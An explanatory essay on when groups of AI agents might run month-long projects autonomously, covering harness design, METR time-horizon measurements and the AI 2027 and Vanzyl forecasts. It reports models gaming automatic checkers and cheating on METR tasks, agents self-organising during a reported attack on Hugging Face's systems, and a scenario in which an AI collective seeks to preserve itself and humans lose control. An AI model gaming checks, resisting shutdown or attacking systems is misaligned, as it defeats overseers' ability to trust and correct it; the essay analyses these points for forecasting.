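# When AI agents might work as autonomous collectives, and how fast the change could come

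## What counts as an autonomous collective, and how its time is measured

An autonomous collective is a group of AI agents that divides up a long project, carries out the parts and checks the results with little or no human direction. Groups of agents already divide up work that lasts hours or days. The forecast is that such groups would complete projects that take a skilled person months, without human direction along the way. Much of the interest is in using them for AI research, because agents that could run research projects alone might speed up the development of their successors.

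Whether such a group is close depends a good deal on how one measures agents' work. People use the hours a human would need to do it, the hours that pass on the clock, or the total hours worked by all the agents. For the same piece of work, these figures can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### From one model to many workers

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, while an agent can also act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, define AI agents as general-purpose systems that work independently towards goals, use tools and interact with their surroundings. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives a shorter engineering definition in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), where an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop.

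*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes one turn of that loop. Software sends the model the history of the work so far and asks for the next step. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request for an action such as opening a file or running a program. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model to start the next turn.

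The harness is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, instructions and memory, and controls when the loop stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words for the same thing, and "harness" has that wider sense here. Anthropic adds that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together.

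Long projects depend heavily on the harness because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory early on because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A report from United Nations University traces common harness features, such as resumable sessions and compressed histories, to practical failures in which agents lost track of the task or repeated work.

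Several copies of one model are identical inside, but they can become different workers through what the harness gives them. Hunt and colleagues list three ways agents can differ: their tools, their instructions and the model they run on. Copies of one model can still differ in the first two, and in their files and history. These differences can be enough to make one copy useful for checking another's work. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, started a reviewer session with no conversation history and gave it only the plan and the evidence. The reviewer found that a model could satisfy the automatic checker on a planned set of tasks without solving them, and the agent rebuilt the set.

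An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task and hands the parts to other agents, called subagents. In Anthropic's system, each subagent has its own context window and needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In early versions, the orchestrator gave vaguer instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

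Hunt and colleagues, whose company sells a rival design, compare the usual kind of subagent to a function call: the parent agent waits until the subagent finishes, subagents cannot talk to each other, and anything a subagent learned but did not return is lost. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a looser arrangement, an experimental feature in which a lead agent starts "teammates" that message each other through mailbox files and take the next free item from a shared task list. The model chooses the size of the team unless the user specifies it. Once the user has switched the feature on, a team can form without the user asking for one.

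### Three quantities

Comparing a group of agents with the forecast requires knowing how long a project the group sustains, how many agents take part, and how much of the work people still direct. Each of these can change without the others.

The number of agents depends on whether one counts agents running at the same moment or every session over the whole project. It is also the least informative measure, because a thousand agents can all be working on unrelated tasks.

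Human direction is harder to define. Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy as the share of decisions that an agent takes without a person. This is a reasonable start, but some decisions matter more than others, and a person who makes only one a week may still set the whole course of the work. Fortune (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI said that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. For the forecast, "little direction" means that a person sets the goal, perhaps answers an occasional question, and reads the result, though the term has no sharp cutoff.

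A researcher might run four coding agents at once, giving each a task that takes several hours. The researcher picks the tasks, checks the output and carries the project from one day to the next, so the agents work for hours but almost entirely under human direction. Running this many agents is now ordinary at OpenAI. More than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four at a time by mid-October 2026, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen, according to the Russian technology outlet iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* notes that OpenAI's count includes subagents that other agents launch. "Four agents" may therefore mean one that a person started and three that it started itself, so the count alone is a poor guide to how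 much directing the person does.

A supervised team with a fixed hierarchy is further along. Nijkamp and colleagues ran one for ten days on the task of reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning (training by reward). A "driver" session woke at intervals, read the state of the project from files, made decisions and handed work to lower-level sessions, while a human checked in once a day. The driver woke 211 times, there were 438 worker sessions, and 25 questions went to the human. The project ran with fairly little direction, but within a structure that the researchers had designed in advance. The tallies don't include how long a person would have needed for the same work, so the run is hard to place on the first quantity.

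Some groups set their own structure. In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, and Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that hundreds of them organised themselves into teams and divided the work without being prompted to do so. The ability had some background in training, since OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, according to Noam Brown, a researcher there. This group comes closest to the forecast on human direction, because nobody designed its hierarchy. But the attack lasted only days, so it is weak evidence about whether the same agents could keep a months-long project on course.

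The forecast event requires more than one agent to work on one project for months with very little direction. A group qualifies whether it invents its own structure or people set the structure beforehand and then leave the group alone, although a fixed structure will be harder to work with if the project changes partway through.

### Three clocks

"How long" is where forecasts most often go wrong, because there are three clocks to read it from.

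Human-equivalent task length measures the size of a project by the time a skilled person would need to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a given success rate. Elapsed time is the wall-clock time between start and finish. Agent-hours are the running times of all the agents added together.

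The first two clocks are connected by the speed at which the agent works:

elapsed time = human hours / speed multiple

A project of one work-month takes about 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year). One agent working at ten times human speed would finish it in 167 / 10 = 16.7 hours. Ten is a round number chosen for illustration. METR, the non-profit where Kwa and colleagues work, tests what AI agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts agents at "several times faster" than humans on the tasks the agents complete, but gives no exact figure because the speed varies with the provider and the harness.

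The formula also assumes that the whole project speeds up. Much real work involves waiting for a training run, a large download or a colleague's approval, and a faster agent does not shorten the wait. If 67 of the 167 hours are spent waiting and the other 100 shrink to 10, the project takes 77 hours, so the agent finishes only a little over twice as fast as a human.

If twenty agents each work one eight-hour day at human speed on separate tasks, they log a total of 160 agent-hours, or about a work-month, but none of them has sustained work for more than a day.

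| Case | Longest single project, in human time | Elapsed time | Agent-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, ten times human speed, one 167-hour project | 167 hours | 16.7 hours | 16.7 |
| Twenty agents, human speed, a separate one-day task each | 8 hours | 8 hours | 160 |
| Twenty agents, ten times human speed, one 167-hour project between them | 167 hours | 50 minutes to 16.7 hours | 16.7 |

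The bottom row ignores coordination, which in practice adds to both the elapsed time and the agent-hours. Its range depends on how much of the project can be done in parallel. If every step needs the result of the one before, nineteen of the agents are idle and the work takes 16.7 hours. If no step depends on any other, the group finishes in 50 minutes, but then it is doubtful that this was ever a 167-hour project. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could hand them to a thousand people. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new fault that only makes sense to someone who knows what came before.

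A recent demonstration consisted mostly of one short task done thousands of times. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes thousands of agents that analysed data from mouse brain cells in 32 minutes. Each agent handled one genetic change, and a further step combined their findings. The researchers estimated that doing the same analysis by hand would take months to a year. Dividing a 2,000-hour working year by 32 minutes gives a "speed" of 3,750 times human, but most of that comes from the number of agents.

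However, no single agent has to last for the whole project. The driver in the ten-day run of Nijkamp and colleagues went through 47 context resets and resumed its work from files each time. The project itself has to last, with later steps building on earlier ones, and the group's files can carry it from one session to the next.

The time a task would take a human is easily confused with the time an agent spends on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its agents' tasks by the estimated hours of human work they need, and The Free Press Journal likewise reported the earlier figures as jobs that would take a human four to eight hours. Fortune wrote of tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", which appears to confuse the two measures. At ten times human speed, an agent does 40 to 80 hours of human work in four to eight hours, so Fortune's wording would make the agents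 look ten times more capable than the measurements do.

### What "subjective months" means

Some forecasts describe agents working for "subjective months", a phrase that comes from the idea of a mind fast enough to do a month of thinking in a day. Subjective time here means the amount of work or thought an agent gets through, expressed as the time a human would need for it. The phrase may not match the first clock, because it doesn't specify whether the work forms one project or many, or whether it belongs to one agent or to all of them. *AI 2027*, for example, is a scenario that gives its AI systems both a number of copies and a speed, which readers may be tempted to multiply. Some readers will also take a "month" to mean a calendar month.

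The readings differ widely. If a month means human-equivalent length, an agent working at ten times human speed finishes a month of work in 16.7 hours. If it means elapsed time, the same agent runs around the clock for 30 days and does 7,200 human hours of work, or about 43 work-months. A forecast based on total agent-hours would be the easiest to meet, and it would already have come true without much notice. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At that rate, a single researcher's agents log a work-month in about seven working days.

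From here on, a collective works for "subjective months" if it completes, without human direction, one connected project that would take a skilled person months. It doesn't matter how quickly the collective finishes or how many agents it uses.

A time horizon also needs a stated success rate. METR (2026) warns that an agent with a 50% time horizon of a given number of hours can't necessarily take over all shorter tasks, because some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take more human labour to fix.

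## Dated scenarios and how they have fared

Two forecasts from April 2025 predicted when AI agents would form autonomous collectives. Aaron Vanzyl expected groups of agents to start organising themselves within months, using existing models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expected the same change in mid-2027, after individual agents had become far more capable.

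### Vanzyl's superorganisms

Vanzyl's forecast begins with what he calls AI corporations, which he expected between April and July 2025. These are groups of dozens to hundreds of agents in an ordinary business hierarchy, such as an AI manager over twenty AI employees. People would still write the prompts, set up the servers and trace faults by hand, but he thought one person running such a corporation could start to build apps or businesses in weeks instead of years.

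In Vanzyl's scenario, "superorganisms" would gradually overtake the corporations between August 2025 and early 2026. A superorganism is a much larger group of agents, potentially millions, that reorganizes itself as it works. People choose its objective, and the agents decide everything else. Vanzyl expected 99.9% of attempts to fail, but thought this wouldn't matter because others would copy the first success. During 2026, the superorganisms would pass work to each other and compete for computing power. By early 2027, AI would have more influence than humans over humanity's future.

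He thought none of this required a major breakthrough, because existing models only needed to be arranged better. He compared them to ants, which get lost and run in circles when alone but find food efficiently and build bridges as a colony. Agents with tools, to-do lists and shared text files could likewise do together what none of them could do alone.

Vanzyl used the word "will" to make the scenario easier to read, but he also listed his doubts. One was that self-organising groups might never beat supervised ones, because the technical barriers are too great, nobody finds the right layout, or people agree not to try. Another was that a closed laboratory might reach superintelligence first through an algorithmic breakthrough. The second is quite a large concession, since it would mean that better models mattered more than better ways of arranging agents.

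A commenter replied that Vanzyl's forecast was too fast compared with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which the shift happens over the course of 2027, after agents can already work for subjective months. The commenter asked Vanzyl to describe his superorganisms in numbers. They also objected to one of his markers for early 2027, the point when the "collective effective intelligence" of AI exceeds that of humans, arguing that nobody can measure this quantity or extend a trend line to it.

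### Coordination or endurance first

Vanzyl's position is strongest for projects that split into short pieces with checkable results. Agents can then pass the work on through shared files, so no single agent has to keep working for months.

But someone has to divide the work. The plan for a long research project changes as results come in, and whoever changes it has to understand why the earlier attempts failed. If the available agents are bad at this, the agent acting as manager is too. The comparison with ants is misleading here because a colony faces the same few tasks for its whole existence, and evolution had a very long time to find an arrangement that suits them. A research project keeps producing new tasks that have no existing arrangement.

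A related argument draws on people instead of ants. Humans together solve problems that no individual can, so AI agents that interact should too. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, finds this argument hollow, even if human, artificial and collective intelligence can be meaningfully compared, which he calls a big "if". Human institutions are good evidence that coordination adds a lot when the members are already competent, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for members losing track of what they are doing.

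But the reply assumes that agents can work for subjective months before they form collectives, and an agent may only manage this with the help of other agents and a good harness. The driver in the ten-day run by Nijkamp and colleagues, for instance, depended on its files. Both sides can accept this, which leaves them disagreeing about how capable an agent must be to read such files and decide sensibly what to do next.

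### How the collective forms in AI 2027

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. The authors wrote each period to follow from the one before, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In the scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027. The model is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, and each OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs. But the AI Futures Project describes large organisations built from Agent-2 copies as "not very effective". This is the opposite of Vanzyl's bet, since arranging many copies of a model far more capable than anything available in 2025 still doesn't produce a good organisation.

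In AI 2027, Agent-3 arrives in March 2027. It can store long-term memories as bundles of numbers instead of written notes, which lets it reason for longer without putting its thoughts into text. Its developers also use a training loop in which they let a model spend a great deal of computation on a problem, then train a new model to reach the same result with less. Coding is fully automated at this point. AI 2027 suggested that this would require AIs that complete 80% of year-long tasks on an extended version of METR's tests, or perhaps 80% of four-month tasks in messier real-world work. The "subjective months" in the reply fit this stage of the scenario.

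In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. That implies four copies per coder, although a footnote puts it at roughly eight. At that speed, the 50,000 coders would do the work of 1.5 million, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, because more coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become the bottleneck. The company keeps its human engineers to manage the agents, partly because the models are still weak at "research taste", the judgement of what to study and which experiments to run.

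OpenBrain trains Agent-3 heavily in large-scale coordination only after this. It gives a thousand copies a research challenge and a few hundred chips, and scores them on what they achieve together.

In the scenario, 250,000 copies write, test and release code by themselves by June 2027. It describes them as a giant corporation of AIs, with its own managers and subdivisions. People give high-level feedback and otherwise struggle to keep up with the results. Research would slow by 50% if all the people left, so human judgement still accounts for a good deal of the progress even though the daily work is autonomous.

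Agent-4 follows in September 2027. A single copy at human speed is already better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human thinking speed, so the group does about a year of thinking every week. OpenBrain's staff can barely follow, and their role resembles that of a board of directors. From here on, people in the story use "Agent-4" to mean the whole group. AI 2027 defends this in a footnote, on the grounds that the copies are much more alike than human employees and have fewer factions. The footnote adds that no single copy minds being shut down, while the collective tries to preserve itself.

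Assuming no rivalry between members is convenient, because rivalry is one of the things that slows human organisations. It doesn't remove other coordination problems, such as duplicated work or a mistake that every copy makes. *AI 2027* places the forecast event, as defined here, between June and September 2027.

### Why the most likely year was earlier than the median

In AI 2027, 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely, though people often quote it as the date they expected. The AI Futures Project gave the authors' medians for fully automated coding as 2028 to 2030. A median can fall later than the most likely year. In an invented example, a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of the event happening by the end of that year is only 25%,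 and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, explains in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) why a scenario's date tends to be earlier than the median forecast. History contains strange, high-impact events, which can slow AI progress more than they can speed it up. A scenario that omits them all is more likely than any other specific scenario, but it is too smooth. Adding a couple would make it more realistic in one way but less likely, because those exact events probably won't occur. MIRI therefore expected readers to look back on *AI 2027* as too fast, and put the median date for its central event, humans losing control of AI, at around 2030 or 2031 instead of the end of 2027.

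A detailed scenario also becomes less likely with each step it adds. If ten developments have to happen in order, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Scenarios are still useful because writing one requires committing to an order of events, and readers can check whether each step has what it needs from the previous one. *AI 2027* starts with competent individual agents, followed by automated coding, then training in coordination, then a collective that runs itself. Vividness and detail don't make a scenario more likely. The AI Futures Project itself thought that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than the scenario depicted.

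### How the authors graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July 2026 note raises this to about 75%, based on a preliminary look at newer data.

The figure is a pace multiplier. A value of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. One rough way to get such a number is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain over the same period. *AI 2027* had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the best actual score at 74.5%, so the gain was 2.5 points instead of 13:

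2.5 / 13 = 0.19

By this division, progress on the test ran at about a fifth of the predicted pace. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judges the same prediction by how late it came true, and rates it much more favorably. It describes a score of 82% at the end of September 2025 as remarkably close, since it was three points short and one month late. It also credits Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August, where Lifland and Kokotajlo use 74.5% for the same model, so part of the disagreement is about which scores to count. The rest comes from the choice of measure, because when the predicted gain is small, a score just short of the prediction can still mean progress was much slower than predicted.

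The overall figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want these to dominate, because they are mainly unsure about what a given amount of computing power will buy. They therefore grouped the predictions into categories and averaged those, which gives 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. (This 75% is unrelated to the one from July.)

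Some of the individual results depend on the AI Futures Project's starting assumptions. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained an error. Uplift, or how many times faster people work with AI help than without it, came out behind schedule mainly because the project lowered its estimate for early 2025. The project explains in a comment that it published the scenario before METR's study of AI-assisted programmers, which found a slowdown, came out. Its uplift estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

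To turn a pace into a delay, one takes the months between publication and the predicted event, divides by the multiplier, and counts forward again:

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to scenario date) / pace

Automated coding was due in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace it takes 23 / 0.65 = 35 months, which moves it to March 2028, a year late. At 75% it takes 31 months and arrives in November 2027, a delay of eight months. The same calculation shifts the later steps, rounded to the nearest month:

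| Step in *AI 2027* | Scenario date | At 65% of the pace | At 75% of the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-3 automates coding | March 2027 | March 2028 | November 2027 |
| Corporation of AIs, with human feedback | June 2027 | August 2028 | March 2028 |
| Agent-4 acts as one collective | September 2027 | January 2029 | July 2028 |

These dates are rougher than they look. The calculation applies one constant to the whole scenario, although AI research itself drives most of the speed in the scenario's 2027, and nothing observed in 2025 tests that part. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and human labour to slow. Allowing for this moved their adjusted dates for the scenario's 2027 events from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's personal median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s, both later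 than the start of that range.

The grade does not test predictions about collectives, because they only appear in the scenario in 2027 and none of the 2025 predictions was about one. The multiplier measures benchmarks, money, computing power and uplift. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found, qualitatively, that AIs were helping a lot with coding in 2025 but less with other parts of AI research. This finding is more relevant, because a collective that runs a research project needs those other parts too.

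The end of 2026 will provide another check. If progress keeps to the scenario's pace, the 80% time horizon will by then be about three working weeks under the authors' 2025 model and about a year under their newer one. The same scenario is therefore compatible with very different time horizons, and Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that the year-end figures will settle whether a takeoff begins in 2027.

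### Vanzyl's dates on the same scale

Vanzyl's first date holds up fairly well. Supervised teams of agents, such as Anthropic's research system, did appear in 2025. But that system answered research questions, which is far from being a corporation that lets one person build a business in weeks.

Vanzyl expected AI agents to begin organising themselves in August 2025, four months after he wrote. The clearest early case came in July 2026, 15 months after he wrote, when a group of OpenAI agents divided itself into teams during the attack on Hugging Face. If that case counts as the start, the shift came at 27% (4 / 15) of the pace he predicted. An earlier, unreported case would raise the figure.

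However, Vanzyl also predicted that superorganisms would be overtaking supervised groups by early 2026, and as of October 2026 there is no public sign that they have. If "early 2026" means February, he allowed ten months for something that hasn't happened in 18, so this change has come at no more than 10/18, or 56%, of the pace he predicted. Stretching the rest of his forecast in the same proportion would move his early-2027 milestone to the second half of 2028 at the earliest. That date isn't worth much, because he expected no clear sign or benchmark when AI's influence passes humanity's.

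So the commenter was right that the forecast was too fast, but *AI 2027* may also have the order of events wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding before it trains its agents to coordinate on a large scale. But OpenAI was training some models alongside other agents by mid-2026, before any company had fully automated coding. Self-organisation has come earlier in the sequence than *AI 2027* predicted, even though most of the scenario's benchmarks are behind schedule. To replace supervised teams on longer projects, Vanzyl's superorganisms would still need far more endurance than the Hugging Face attack required.

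## Tests of how long a single agent can work

Most of the evidence on how long an agent can work comes from METR's time horizon, which measures one agent at a time. The leading models of 2026 succeed half the time on tasks that take a person somewhere between 16 hours and a working week. That horizon would have to double two to three and a half times to reach a work-month of 167 hours. The dispute is over how fast those doublings will come and whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real projects.

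### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which stops one very slow person from dominating the average. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

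The tasks take people anywhere from a second to many hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes 66 single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds each, and another set of problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. One of the longest tasks is to write a payment system that matches transactions across time zones and currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* gives the recorded human time as 23 hours 37 minutes.

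METR then connects a model to a harness and tries it on a few practice tasks to fix spurious failures. After that, it runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and tokens. Reviewers check any run in which the agent may have cheated by getting a passing score without solving the problem, and rescore it if necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

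p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The slope β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6, so the odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.8 each time the task length doubles. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. The drop is large because a longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

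On a curve with this slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 12% of work-month tasks, if the curve holds that far beyond the tasks METR has timed. A group could run many copies in the hope that one succeeds, but this only helps on tasks where the outcome varies between attempts. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

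### From minutes to a working week

The first five rows below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January using a larger set of 228 tasks. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last row is METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026.

| Model | Release or test date | 50% horizon | Interval |
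| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

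METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the January values are slightly out of date.

Mythos Preview's horizon at an 80% success rate is about 3 hours, close to what the average slope would give. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at 4 hours. The 50% and 80% horizons haven't always risen together. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that older models had about the same 80% horizon. A record at 50% may be a poor guide to how much work one can safely leave to an agent.

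The intervals get wider towards the bottom of the table because METR is running out of tasks that models fail. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. This makes it hard to tell whether the jump in early 2026 was real or a statistical accident. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the task set "nearly saturated", and METR's tracker marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

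With so few long tasks, a handful of runs can also change the result greatly. METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reportedly ranges from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how one scores runs in which the model cheated. The low figure would be shorter than Mythos Preview's horizon, and the high one would be longer than a work-month. On a curve of average slope, the model's success rate on an 11-hour task would be 50% with the low figure and 94% with the high one. Counting cheating as failure makes more sense for an unsupervised project, because later steps would build on work that the agent never did.

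### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR has since updated its tests with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports new evaluations of public models.

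Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and come without an interval or a stated success rate, so they deserve less weight than those in the table above. But they suggest that the horizon kept growing after the old tasks could no longer measure it.

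The update also included work that could not be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this to developers' use of reinforcement learning to train models. The method works best when software can immediately check an answer, as in coding and maths, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction.

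This weakness matters more for a collective than for a coding assistant, because a collective's orchestrator has to choose the tasks itself. A poor early choice can waste the work of every subagent below it.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. In METR's January estimates, the horizon doubled every 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Reports on METR's chart often give a doubling time of four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, puts recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

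Part of the measured acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though METR used mostly the same models for both trends. METR thinks the new tasks are probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty.

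Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a method that allows a curved relationship between human time and difficulty. The paper found that difficulty for AIs barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through part of this easier range in 2024, so a trend that begins there could exaggerate how fast they improve on long tasks.

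The fast pace doesn't seem to be an artefact of the easy tasks, because a rough calculation that starts after the easy stretch of tasks also shows fast growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours about 13 months later. Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, or one every 3.25 months. The starting and ending figures are both uncertain.

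It is harder to say whether this faster growth will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power, because a company can expand a small part of its budget very quickly but not a large one. However, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, reports that the author's forecasts for all of 2026 already looked much too conservative after a month.

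### When the trend reaches a work-month

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current horizon. From 16 hours at 50%, it is log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4. From 3.1 hours at 80%, it is log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.75. Counting forward from March 2026 gives these dates:

| Success rate | Doublings needed | Every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
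| 50% | 3.4 | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 80% | 5.75 | August 2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Naam's higher starting figure of 4 hours would bring the second row forward by one to three months. The interval for Mythos Preview affects the dates more. With a doubling every four months, a true horizon of 8.5 hours would put the 50% date in August 2027, while one of 55 hours would have put it in September 2026.

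The report about GPT-6 Astra is a weak test of the columns. A horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 should have grown to about 60 hours by Astra's release in early September at the fastest rate, 42 hours at the four-month rate, and 28 hours at the slowest. Astra's reported figure, a 40-hour working week, is closest to the middle column. But METR measured the two models on different task sets, so the match may be luck. Two more doublings at 3.6 months each would take Astra's figure to a work-month in about April 2027.

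Progress has so far been faster than METR first projected. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that agents could do a wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years if the seven-month trend continued. If the Astra figure is right, a model reached that length on METR's tasks about 18 months later. However, doing a wide range of real week-long tasks is harder than doing those in a benchmark.

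The 80% row is the better guide for an unsupervised project, though even at that success rate one attempt in five fails. The table also uses constant doubling times, but AI help with research could shorten them as the models improve.

### Benchmark tasks and real projects

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn "almost nothing" from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a very small, biased sample. Much of his argument about the tasks draws on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Software must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. Few of the tasks involve a scarce resource, and in few of them does a single mistake have serious consequences.

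METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. It argues that the trend can be informative even when the measured level is wrong, and it has found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, though with very different horizons. If real projects were ten times harder for agents than the benchmark suggests, they would need another 3.3 doublings to complete a month of work. At four months per doubling, the table's dates would be about 13 months too early, though the table would still have some use.

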